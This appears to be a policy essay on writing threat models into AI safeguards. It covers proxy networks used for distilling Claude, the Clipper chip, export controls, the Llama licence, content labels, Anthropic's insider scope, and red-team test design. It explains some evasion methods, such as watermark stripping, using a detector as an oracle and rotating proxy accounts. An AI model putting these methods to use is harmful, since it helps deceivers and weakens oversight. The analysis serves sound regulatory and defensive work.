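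The developers allegedly bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other leading models without permission. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

Limits on each account are a weak safeguard here because the accounts averaged only about 690 exchanges each. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, a network of 20,000 accounts could still have made two million a day and matched MiniMax's total within a week. A better control is to look for many accounts that share a payment method, are active at the same hours or send variations of the same request.

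Even that shows only what one company can see. The proxies also opened accounts on other companies' cloud platforms and sold access to other developers' models. ARI argues that current rules mostly address what a single developer does with its own technology, while AI capabilities also spread through published research, open-weight models and distillation. If a law required only Anthropic to improve its monitoring, the proxies could send more of their customers to its competitors.

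It seems more useful to assign duties according to each intermediary's role. Cloud platforms deceived by proxies need the technical warning signs that Anthropic says it now shares with them. Authorised resellers need a clear duty to identify their own customers. The proxies are accomplices, so targeting their payments and owners makes more sense than sending them questionnaires.

### Ownership restrictions

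A Chinese company can have a subsidiary in Singapore with a local address, a local bank account and honest local staff. A rule based only on the customer's location will not block this subsidiary, but ownership restrictions will, because they cover customers with Chinese parent companies.

The November chip rule does this with a test based on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Anthropic similarly does not sell Claude to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In September 2025, it tightened this policy to exclude companies that are more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve.

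These restrictions work best on companies that use their real names, such as subsidiaries of large firms, which have public accounts and reputations and can't easily pose as someone else. But ownership is only a rough guide to control. A parent with 49 per cent of the shares may run a company through contracts or by choosing its directors, and a nominee can hold shares for an undisclosed owner. The fraudulent Claude accounts avoided ownership checks on the users because the customer was the proxy.

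The restrictions also apply to firms that pose little danger. A European carmaker with a Chinese majority owner might want a model only to answer customers' emails. A blanket ban is easier to enforce, because nobody has to judge what such a firm intends, but it sends legitimate business to Chinese suppliers. Licences for particular uses would be fairer but require inspectors to check that the firm kept to them.

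### Do customer checks burden the wrong people?

Critics of customer checks object that honest firms bear the cost and lose their privacy, while determined actors hide behind front companies. They are partly right. A small company in Brazil now needs a licence for chips it does not intend to smuggle, and an intelligence service can run a front company with real employees and customers.

A threshold can remove much of the burden of checking customers. Suppose a cloud provider has 100,000 customers, 50 of whom rent enough computing to train a powerful model, and a thorough check costs $5,000 per customer. Checking everyone would cost $500 million, but checking only those 50 would cost $250,000. The threshold in the November rule works similarly. But it would do little against distillation, because each proxy account looks small.

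The loss of privacy is modest if providers check only ownership, payment and the amount of computing used, and do not inspect customers' files. Legislators can also limit how long providers keep the records and who may see them.

Some front companies are also easier to spot than the objection implies. According to the Super Micro indictment, which Epoch AI quotes, the company buying the servers "did not have the capacity to store or use" them. A seller could have discovered this by asking for proof of floor space and electricity supply. A false answer would also give prosecutors something to charge, as in the $170 million case. Customer checks will not reliably stop a state's best front companies, so a proposal that relies on them should list those companies as out of scope.

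### When a contractor delivers the model to a government

Governments often get a model through a contractor instead of buying it from the developer. In November 2024, for instance, Anthropic and the data-analysis company Palantir announced that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude through Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. The developer then has a contract with the contractor, which has a separate contract with the agency.

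A contract generally binds only the parties that agree to it. The developer's terms bind the agency only if the agency has accepted them, either directly or because the contractor copied them into its own agreement with the agency. Otherwise, the official using the model must follow the contractor's terms and the law, but not the developer's terms.

The two contracts can also conflict. Suppose a developer forbids mass surveillance and the contractor promises the Pentagon "any lawful use". If the Pentagon orders surveillance that its lawyers consider lawful, the contractor has to break one of the contracts. It will probably break the one with the developer, since the Pentagon pays it. The developer can sue the contractor or stop supplying it, but stopping supply might also cut off agencies that kept to the terms.

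A developer that wants its limits to reach the agency using its model should require every contractor and subcontractor to pass them on, and should make the agency's written acceptance a condition of supply. The contracts should also specify which terms prevail if they conflict and who can inspect how the agency uses the model. The contractor is a poor choice of inspector because it would have to accuse its own customer to report a breach.

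## Four safeguards that aimed at the wrong actor

A drafter can see on paper that a contractor shouldn't be asked to inspect its own customer, but similar mistakes have made it into laws, licences and finished products. Four well-documented cases are the Clipper chip, the export controls on hacking software, the licence for Meta's Llama models and the labels on AI-generated content. Supporters of each publicly named a target, but the design mostly constrained someone else.

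| Safeguard | Stated aim | Actor the design assumed | Actor that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Keep criminals from hiding behind encryption | A criminal who buys the same encrypted phone as everyone else | A criminal who buys a different one |
| Controls on intrusion software | Stop firms selling spyware to repressive states | Anyone who exports certain hacking tools | The spyware seller, and the government that licenses the sale |
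| Llama licence | Keep the model out of military use | A user who fears a lawsuit | A foreign army |
| Labels on AI content | Reduce deception | Companies and publishers that follow the law | A deceiver who removes the label or never adds one |

### The Clipper chip

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but leave the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own secret key, which combined two random numbers. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two independent bodies would each generate one of the numbers and keep it in a database. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both numbers and decode the calls. The Clinton administration wanted to give law-abiding people strong encryption and "prevent criminals from using it to hide their illegal activities", but using the chip was voluntary.

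Critics immediately asked why a criminal would choose a phone whose calls the police could decode. In July 1993 John Podesta, an assistant to the president, conceded in written answers to a privacy group that people "intent on thwarting authorized wiretaps" would buy other encryption, or encrypt their calls twice. But he expected the "vast majority" of buyers to choose Clipper because it would be secure, easy to use and widely available.

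The actual target was therefore narrower than the press statement suggested. The plan was aimed at criminals who give no thought to encryption and buy whatever phone is in the shop. This was reasonable, since plenty of criminals are careless, but the plan worked only if nearly everyone else bought the chip too.

The government had ways to encourage companies to adopt Clipper. American law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that the government made it clear it would not license products it could not break. AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device in 1992, and the government persuaded it to replace the device's ordinary encryption with Clipper, promising to buy a large number. AT&T recalled the earlier model. The new one cost more than $1,000, and no other company ever released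 a full product based on the scheme.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, then at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, examined what stopped someone from using the chip's strong encryption without giving the government access. At the start of each call, the chip sent a block of data containing its serial number, an encrypted copy of the key for that call, and a checksum (a short number that shows whether the block is intact). The chip at the other end would not decode anything until it received a valid block.

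The receiving chip could not check the serial number or the encrypted key because it did not have the other chip's secrets. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which a block of random data has a one in 65,536 chance of passing. A computer could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The other phone would then work normally, but the police would find nothing useful in the block.

The government replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, which pointed out that Blaze's method of cheating with a Clipper phone took 28 minutes by his own estimate, too long to wait at the start of a phone call. It added that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would "most likely choose simpler alternatives", such as a device without key escrow. This was probably true, but it damaged the stated aim more than Blaze's discovery did, because it meant that a determined criminal would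 not be using a Clipper phone.

A written threat model would have listed careless and careful criminals separately. The careful ones did not have to pass through the control point, so Clipper failed the first of the five tests for them. The threat model would also have included spies who wanted to steal the keys and officials who wanted to misuse them. Podesta explained that the databases would hold only serial numbers and parts of keys, not names. Leaving out names would protect people's identities if someone stole the data, but the keys would still be valuable to a thief who could intercept calls.

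Aiming at the wrong actor does little to explain why Clipper failed, however. Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end but that the scheme would have failed anyway. Few people bought the chip because it required special hardware, while software could increasingly encrypt data at almost no cost, and because many distrusted a secret government design with a government key. Even if the chip had been popular, its threat model meant it would have disappointed the police in the cases they cared about most.

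By the end of the 1990s, the government had given up on key escrow and relaxed the export rules. This damaged wiretapping less than officials had feared. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretap cases and got the evidence they wanted in all six. They could often get the unencrypted conversation from a computer at one end. Those figures predate the spread of encrypted messaging apps, so they are a poor guide to wiretapping today.

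### Export controls on intrusion software

During the Arab Spring uprisings, people learned that repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents. In response, Britain and France negotiated new entries in 2013 on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of then 41 countries that coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. The entries covered "intrusion software" and systems that monitor internet traffic. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, explains that exporters can still export listed items if they get a licence from their own government, and that each member country writes its own rules.

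The intended targets were firms such as Hacking Team, which sold surveillance kits to police and intelligence agencies. But the text described a kind of technology. It defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's defences, and to either extract data or change how a program runs. The controls covered products that operate or communicate with this software, and any "technology" for developing it, but not the software itself.

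Security researchers handle the same technology every day. Someone who discovers a flaw in a program usually writes a short piece of code, called an exploit, to prove the flaw is real, and sends it to the company that can fix it. If the company is abroad, the researcher has exported technology for intrusion software. Symantec and FireEye, which sell security products, complained that the definition could also cover legitimate programs that alter other software to protect it.

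The American version made this worse. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule in May 2015, according to Covington's *Cyber surveillance* (2018). It would have required companies to get licences to export ordinary penetration-testing products, which organisations use to attack their own systems and find weaknesses. The bureau said that sending any exploit abroad or showing it to a foreign national might require a licence. A researcher in Ohio might have needed one to share an exploit with a German colleague at the next desk. The draft also removed exemptions for software on general sale and made no exception for research.

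After many objections, the Commerce Department withdrew the draft. The United States then asked the other members to narrow the text. It failed to persuade them in December 2016 and tried again the following year. In April 2017 an industry coalition that included BSA (2017), a software trade association, called for controls that "reach only their intended targets".

In December 2017 the members agreed on several changes:

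- The controls now cover software "specially designed" for the command and control of intrusion software, instead of anything designed to operate or communicate with it.
- Updates that the owner of a system has authorised are exempt.
- The controls on technology no longer apply to the disclosure of flaws or the response to a cyberattack.
- National authorities keep the right to check that exporters are complying.

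According to CyberScoop, government officials, companies and researchers broadly welcomed the agreement. Hinck was more cautious, because the broad definition remained and some security tools fit neither exemption. A later American rule depended more on who was receiving the tools. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that the rule restricts exports for malicious purposes and to certain governments, but broadly permits legitimate security work.

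A comparison of the two actors shows where the 2013 text went wrong.

| | Spyware company | Security researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sell surveillance to a government | Get a flaw fixed |
| Skill | High | High |
| Tools | Exploits, and software to deliver and control them | Exploits, and software to test them |
| Who receives the work | A police or intelligence agency | The maker of the faulty product, or other researchers |
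| Consent of the person whose device is attacked | None | Usually given, or the device is the researcher's own |

The text based its rule on tools, which are nearly the same in both columns. A drafter with this table would have looked for a rule based on the recipient or the purpose, as the later changes partly did. The drafters might also have explicitly excluded defensive research from the start, leaving the American bureau less room to extend the controls to it.

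The table leaves out an important actor, the government that issues the licences. It may want the export revenue or good relations with the buyer's intelligence service. The EU put intrusion software on its own control list in 2015, but Hinck reports continuing revelations that European companies had sold surveillance kits to Middle Eastern dictators. But the controls did influence at least one seller. Just Security reported that VUPEN, which sold exploits to governments, responded to the 2013 changes by restricting its sales to approved agencies in approved countries.

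The people behind this safeguard had a clearer idea of their target than those in the other three cases. The error was in the drafting, and the American bureau made it worse. Fixing it was slow because all the members had to agree on new wording. A written threat model might have helped someone catch the error earlier, but only if that person knew how researchers work. The United States added technical experts to its negotiating team in 2016, after the draft had failed. Explicitly exempting researchers would also have created a loophole, since a spyware company can call itself a research firm.

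### Meta's Llama licence

Meta lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, but its policy for Llama 3 prohibits uses including "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage" (Meta). In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military use anyway (Pomfret and Pang, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, 2024).

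The result was ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering military questions. Its six creators came from three institutions, two of which belong to the army's Academy of Military Science. They used a version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. (Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2, but the release date they give, February 2023, is the first Llama's.) The creators hoped to use ChatBIT later for strategic planning and command decisions, but did not specify whether it was in service.

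It is unclear how much the army gained. The researchers trained ChatBIT on only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, a vice-president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, takes the work more seriously. ChatBIT did better on military questions than Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama. In a separate project, experts from the state aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar. In a simulation, this raised their jamming strategies' scores by about 25 to 31 per cent.

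Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". This had no practical effect. The Llama 3.2 licence lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks the terms, and the user must then delete the model. California courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes. To enforce its terms, Meta would need to discover the breach, identify who was responsible, win a case in California and find someone able to carry out the judgment.

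This could work against an American company, which has offices, bank accounts and staff within the court's reach. But the Academy of Military Science has little that a California court could seize, and a Chinese court is very unlikely to order China's army to delete useful software. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". Meta can't switch the model off either, because it gave up that control when it published the weights.

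Days after the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. The Deccan Herald described this as a shift from Meta's ban on military use. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, gave examples ranging from summarising aircraft maintenance documents to planning operations. Meta soon extended the permission to Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In September 2025, it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions (Kaplan, 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*).

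Kaplan explained that Llama suited this work because governments could download it, train it on secret data and run it without sending anything to an outside company. Those same features had let the Chinese researchers use it without Meta's knowledge.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* still contains the general ban, but a government agency that wants to do something the terms prohibit can write to the company, according to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. Meta has granted exceptions mostly to governments and contractors in countries where a breach of contract has real consequences. The ban still matters to, say, a small defence firm in Switzerland that does business with American companies, but it also still covers the armies that can most easily ignore it.

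One extra line in a written threat model could have stated that the licence does not constrain foreign armies. Meta would then have had to decide whether to publish the weights knowing that armies would use them. It might well have published them anyway. William Hannas of Georgetown's CSET doubted that anyone could keep such technology from China, and Chinese companies have since produced the leading open-weight models.

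Meta's lawyers very likely understood this. The licence works well enough for other purposes. It lets Meta disown harmful uses, and it requires services with more than 700 million users to seek a separate licence, a term aimed at large companies that courts can reach. Meta decided to publish the weights for commercial and strategic reasons, and that decision explains what happened better than a faulty threat model does. A legislator would be mistaken to count the licence as protection against foreign armies.

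### Labels on AI-generated content

A provenance label records where a picture, recording or text came from. It can be metadata, which is information attached to a file, or a watermark, which is a pattern in the content itself, usually too faint for people to notice. The creator can digitally sign metadata so that others can detect later changes to it. A newspaper can use signed metadata to show that a photograph came from its own camera, and an AI company can use either method to show that its model produced an image.

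Governments often present labels as a remedy for deception. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) says that labels help people recognise AI content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". But the legal duties fall on companies that provide AI systems and on people who publish the results. The duties work only if both groups comply, and someone planning a fraud has good reason not to.

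Avoiding a label takes little skill. A screenshot copies a picture but not its metadata. Cropping, compressing or redrawing an image can damage a watermark, although some watermarks survive better than others. The simplest method is to generate the image using an open-weight model with the marking code switched off.

Both the EU and California began to require labels in August 2026. In the EU, anyone who publishes a deepfake, or AI-generated text on a matter of public interest, must label it clearly. AI companies must also mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, companies had until 2 December to start marking the output of systems that were on the market before 2 August. A company that fails to add these marks faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act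 Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The voluntary code that accompanies the EU rules calls for signatories to use several layers of marking, including digitally signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Companies cannot always tell how to mark their output because the EU is still writing common technical standards (凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report). The marking duty does not cover systems that only help with editing and leave the user's material largely unchanged.

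California's law applies to publicly accessible AI services with more than a million monthly users, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). These services must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label, and provide a free tool that detects AI content. The National Law Review notes that the law does not cover text. *California Assembly Bill 853* requires large online platforms to start checking for provenance data in 2027, and makers of cameras and recorders to offer hidden marks on new devices from 2028.

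| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the duty binds | Providers of generative AI; publishers of deepfakes and some AI text | AI services with over a million monthly users; later, large platforms and makers of cameras and recorders |
| What it covers | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video |
| A deceiver's easiest way round | An open-weight model without marking | The same, or a service too small for the law to cover |

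California's free detection tool could even help a deceiver. Someone trying to remove a mark can keep altering the picture and uploading it until the tool no longer finds the mark. Blaze used the Clipper chip in much the same way, testing random blocks on the receiving chip to find which ones it would accept. A provider can limit how often each person uses the tool, but a deceiver may need only one picture that gets past it.

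The share of AI content that carries a label is a misleading measure of success. Suppose people post 1,000 realistic AI images, of which 900 are harmless and 100 are deceptive. Labels survive on 80 per cent of the harmless images but only 5 per cent of the deceptive ones, because deceivers remove them. That leaves 720 + 5 = 725 images with labels. A platform could announce that nearly three-quarters of AI images are labelled, even though 95 of the 100 deceptive ones are not.

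About 35 per cent of the 275 unlabelled images are deceptive, compared with 10 per cent of all the AI images. Viewers who have learned to look for labels may trust those unlabelled images more than they would have before. Any measure of how well labels survive therefore needs to separate accidental loss, such as when a website compresses a picture, from deliberate removal.

Supporters of labels can reply that most people who make AI content are not trying to deceive anyone. A joke image may spread far beyond the person who made it, and a label that stays attached can prevent an honest misunderstanding. Labels may also catch lazy deceivers. A newspaper that can prove its photographs are genuine also has a useful defence when someone dismisses one as fake.

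This is a good case for labels, provided legislators state that aim. Provenance marks from cameras are especially suitable because the photographer wants the mark to survive. If enough genuine pictures carried one, a missing mark might eventually be a reason for caution. That is a long way off, and distrusting unmarked pictures would be unfair to people with old cameras or good reasons to stay anonymous, such as someone filming police abuse.

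It is too soon to call labelling a failure, because the EU's marking duty has applied to older systems only since 2 December 2026. But a mistaken threat model explains the gap between promise and likely result better here than in the other three cases. Better engineering could make watermarks survive editing, but it would not add them to the output of models that don't use them. Politics probably encourages the mistake, because many companies can accept labels and the public can easily understand them.

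A written threat model would have assigned deliberate deception to other safeguards. The EU introduced one such safeguard on the day its grace period for marking ended. It banned both the sale and the use of AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover. Anonymous offenders are still hard to find, but removing a label does not exempt them from the ban.

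### Warning signs

These four cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often similar designs succeed. They do share some features that a drafter can look for in a proposal.

The clearest warning sign is that the target can easily avoid the safeguard. A criminal could buy another phone, and someone who wants to deceive people can use another model. A drafter can test for this by imagining what the target would do the day after the rule takes effect. If the target could get around the safeguard with an ordinary purchase or a free download, it constrains only people who don't mind it or don't think about it.

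A safeguard's announcement may also describe a different target from its operative text. The White House spoke of criminals when it launched a voluntary product. Britain and France were worried about spyware companies, but the text they negotiated described software. It helps to underline the actor in the press release and the actor in the clause that creates the duty, then ask how constraining the second would affect the first.

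Supporters of a safeguard may also measure its success by counting the people who comply. Podesta's "vast majority" of buyers would have included very few of the people the police most wanted to listen to. The share of images with labels also measures only compliance. Everyone who lawfully downloads Llama accepts its licence, so the number of acceptances doesn't measure whether the licence constrains armies.

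Podesta and NIST both acknowledged that determined criminals would avoid Clipper, but the administration kept presenting it as an answer to crime. An admission like this belongs in the proposal's statement of scope, where legislators will see it before they vote.

Complaints from people who are not under suspicion also deserve attention. Companies object to most regulation, so the volume of complaints proves little. The objections to the 2015 export rule were persuasive because researchers could point to a specific, useful activity it would have obstructed, namely sending an exploit to the company that could fix the flaw.

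Meta exempted the American military and its allies one group at a time, and each exemption removed users who might otherwise have obeyed the ban. A drafter who grants an exception should check again who the rule still covers, because those left may be mostly actors the safeguard could never constrain.

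## How to write a threat model into a rule, test it and revise it

A threat model changes what people do only once it is part of a law, licence, contract or company policy. A clause that sets one out needs seven parts:

- Target actors: whom the safeguard must constrain, and how much skill, time, money and access they have.
- Excluded actors: whom it does not claim to constrain, why, and who is responsible for them instead.
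- Assumptions: what has to be true for the safeguard to work, such as the developer alone holding the weights.
- Operator: who runs the safeguard, and who can overrule them.
- Required strength: a result that the safeguard could fail to reach in a test.
- Evidence: who tests the safeguard, how, and who sees the results.
- Triggers for revision: events that oblige someone to reconsider the clause, and a date for doing so even if nothing happens.

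Drafters often use a phrase such as "appropriate measures" where a rule should say how strong a safeguard must be. No safeguard can fail that standard, because nobody knows what failure would look like. The rule could instead set a limit that a safeguard can fail, such as allowing at most one impostor in ten to obtain an account.

### What two existing texts ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers who want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse:

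1. State what the safeguards must achieve.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of a system, some keep threat actors away from it altogether, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and give the reasoning to outsiders to criticise.

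The first step is to turn a rule for users into a claim about the safeguards. In the institute's example, a company policy forbids users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with a model. The developer would rewrite this as a requirement that its safeguards prevent users from doing so, which a red team can check. But "users" could mean a teenager or an intelligence agency, and no known safeguard stops both. The institute says it is "valuable" to add the threat actors and assumptions. A legislator who borrows the process should require developers to add them.

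The EU's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models is stricter about actors, at least for theft. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company that signs the code must define a "Security Goal" that specifies the threat actors its security measures are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other actors the company expects. The company must then tell the European AI Office how its measures meet the goal. A model is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable one, presumably because a thief would have little reason to steal it.

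| Part of the clause | UK five steps | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Target actors | Recommended | Required for theft and unauthorised access |
| Excluded actors, with reasons | No separate item | No separate item |
| Assumptions | Recommended | Required, along with foreseeable conditions that would undermine the company's case |
| Operator | The developer | The company, which must assign responsibility at every level of its organisation |
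| Required strength | The developer decides | The company decides what makes the risk acceptable |
| Evidence | Red-team results, tests on existing datasets, automated attacks | Tests under attack, usually with independent evaluators; security reviews |
| Revision | Regular reassessment | Every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions; sooner after incidents or major changes |

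Neither text has a separate place to list excluded actors, so readers have to work out who is missing. The EU's categories are also so broad that a company could name the right one and prepare only for its weakest members. "Non-state external threats", for example, could describe either a hobbyist with $1,000 or a gang with $1 million, two levels apart on RAND's scale.

When a rule uses a fixed numerical threshold, the actors it covers can change without anyone amending the rule. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the top category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that it would apply to about five to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold or add other tests, and to review the chapter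 regularly, for example every two years.

### Who counts as an insider? Anthropic's 2025 security standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, came closer to a full clause than most. Its AI Safety Level 3 security standard required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and it listed those attackers.

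| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| Internal employees, for "basic" insider risk | "Sophisticated" insiders |
| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders working for a state |

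Anthropic also explained in the policy that it left out the strongest outside attackers because it expected further tests to confirm that the model would not make them meaningfully more dangerous.

The trouble came from a footnote. Before 14 May 2025, the policy expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. An insider counted as sophisticated if they had lasting access to systems that process the weights, or could request temporary access. This definition depended on access alone, so a researcher with no espionage skills could meet it.

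Anthropic explained the change in a changelog reproduced in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk. This is a fair reason to ignore an employee who wants the model for private use, but a weaker reason to ignore one who would publish the weights, because a single leak could give everyone an unguarded model.

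Claude also runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Critics asked what the policy promised about the people who work there.

The critics took "insider" to mean someone who works for Anthropic, because the policy spoke of "internal employees" and dealt with suppliers elsewhere. An Amazon or Google team that stole the weights on an executive's orders would therefore count as a corporate espionage team, which was in scope. The critics argued that such a team could get unlimited physical access to the machines and probably extract the weights, so Anthropic was probably in breach of its own policy. They did not think a theft was likely. One estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

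An Anthropic employee, replying in a personal capacity, took "insider" to mean anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, which is close to the US government's definition. On this reading, people at a cloud company who were authorised to access the weights were sophisticated insiders and out of scope. Their colleagues who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation were in scope, and the employee believed Anthropic was well protected against them. The employee was not sure why the footnote referred to access to systems rather than to the weights, and promised to push for clearer wording.

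The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Anthropic's deputy head of information security said that the same protections applied in cloud data centres as elsewhere. Another participant pointed to Amazon hardware, examined by an outside security firm, that was designed so that no operator can read a customer's data. The critics replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating such designs, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on precautions that data centres did not yet normally take.

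Better drafting could have settled who was in scope, though not how secure the hardware was. The critics' reading of "sophisticated insider" covered perhaps 50 to 100 people. By one critic's estimate, the footnote's literal wording could cover 2,000 to 3,000. A clearer version might have read: "An insider is anyone whom Anthropic has authorised to read the weights, whoever employs them. All other staff of a cloud provider are outsiders with physical access, including when they act on their employer's orders." Anthropic could then have said whether each group was in scope and why.

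Anthropic's current policy drops fixed lists of controls for future models. The company found such lists "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe what argument a developer should make and which actors that argument should address. For models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons, the argument must cover individuals and fairly small teams. For models that could automate AI research, it must also cover top-tier states and malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access". Anthropic expects this to require controls on staff up to and including the chief executive. These requirements are from version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 and which Anthropic still listed as the latest version on 2 December.

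Anthropic's policy names the company's own chief executive as someone to constrain, which few company documents do. However, this part of the policy is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. The policy still does not define "insider", so a reader cannot tell whether the term includes a cloud provider's staff.

### How to match the test to the actor

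A red team stands in for the target actor, so its results are informative only to the extent that it resembles that actor. The EU code requires testers to be at least as able as the relevant misuse actors to draw out what a model can do. It gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Five testers would put in 100 working days over that period. A state operation with 100 people working for a year would put in about 25,000, so the test would represent 0.4 per cent of its effort. The same test might involve considerably more effort than an amateur would make.

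Organisers should compare the team with the actor on four points, and correct for any shortfall or say that they could not.

| | Common shortfall | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Testers know AI but not the target's trade | Recruit people who do, or limit the claim to weaker actors |
| Time | The test ends after a few weeks | Record how success rises with time, and extend the trend cautiously |
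| Money | Testers can't buy what criminals buy | Price the missing items and give testers a substitute |
| Access | Testers start with an ordinary account | Give them the login or document that a real attacker might steal |

Giving testers what an attacker might steal also lets them test some attacks that they couldn't legally carry out in full. A red team can't bribe an employee, but the organiser can give it the login that a bribe would have bought. The test then measures only what happens after the bribe, so somebody has to estimate separately how hard it would be to bribe an employee.

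Other gaps have no good correction. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that imitating an attacker realistically can be dangerous or unethical, for example if it means making a volatile substance. Testers can substitute a harmless task, but the results may mislead, because a model's performance on one task can be poor evidence of its performance on another that looks similar.

If the developer is a target actor, testers also need protection from the developer. The EU code forbids a company from storing or analysing independent evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise the company could learn the test questions and fix only the weaknesses the evaluators were about to find.

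A clean result from a small test proves less than it seems to. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts this is 26 per cent, for 30 it is 9.5 per cent and for 60 it is 4.9 per cent. Only attempts at the target actor's full strength should count towards *n*. If students make 50 quick attempts and professionals make ten serious ones, *n* is 60 for a safeguard meant to stop a student, but only ten for one meant to stop a professional criminal.

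The test report should also list the actors and methods that nobody tried. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the company's goal of having an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward programme combined. In October 2026 the company announced that it had met this goal, after comparing an automated system with reward schemes for its biological weapons classifiers that ran from April to September. The result is impressive evidence about the people who compete for rewards, but not about attacks on the vetting of customers or about a state agency with a large staff. Anthropic had itself written that it may in future need to stop actors more sophisticated than its earlier methods could simulate.

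### A worked example: vetted access to a model that finds software flaws

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer vetted access to models that are very good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its general models block most cyber work, but approved professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. OpenAI refuses fewer requests from vetted defenders. Individuals can verify their identity online and companies apply through a representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

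Giving vetted users access to powerful models has large benefits. Partners in an Anthropic programme found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). But vetting also changes which actors matter. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who may use them. With that shift, impostors and account thieves become a bigger worry than jailbreaks.

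Suppose a legislator wants to regulate such programmes and starts with this clause:

> Providers shall offer advanced cyber capabilities only to trusted users and shall take appropriate measures to prevent misuse by malicious actors.

Everyone can support this clause, and almost any programme complies with it. A provider that checks only email addresses could call its users trusted. The clause also leaves open whether "malicious actors" include an approved customer's employee, a foreign intelligence service or the provider itself.

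Here is a more precise version. All the numbers in it are invented.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Target actors | (a) An impostor, who applies under a false identity or through a front company. (b) An account thief, who takes over an approved account. (c) A dishonest user, meaning anyone with a login from an approved customer, whoever employs them. Each has professional hacking skills, one helper, one month and $20,000. |
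| Excluded actors | Intelligence services, because they can run a genuine security firm for years; the national cyber security agency must plan for them. Criminal groups with larger budgets, because tests at that level would cost too much; the police must share warnings about them with providers. The provider's staff and management, because they run the safeguard; the rules on internal use of models apply to them. |
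| Assumptions | Only the provider holds the weights. The provider, or an automated monitor it controls, can examine every session. No open-weight model is equally good at finding flaws. |
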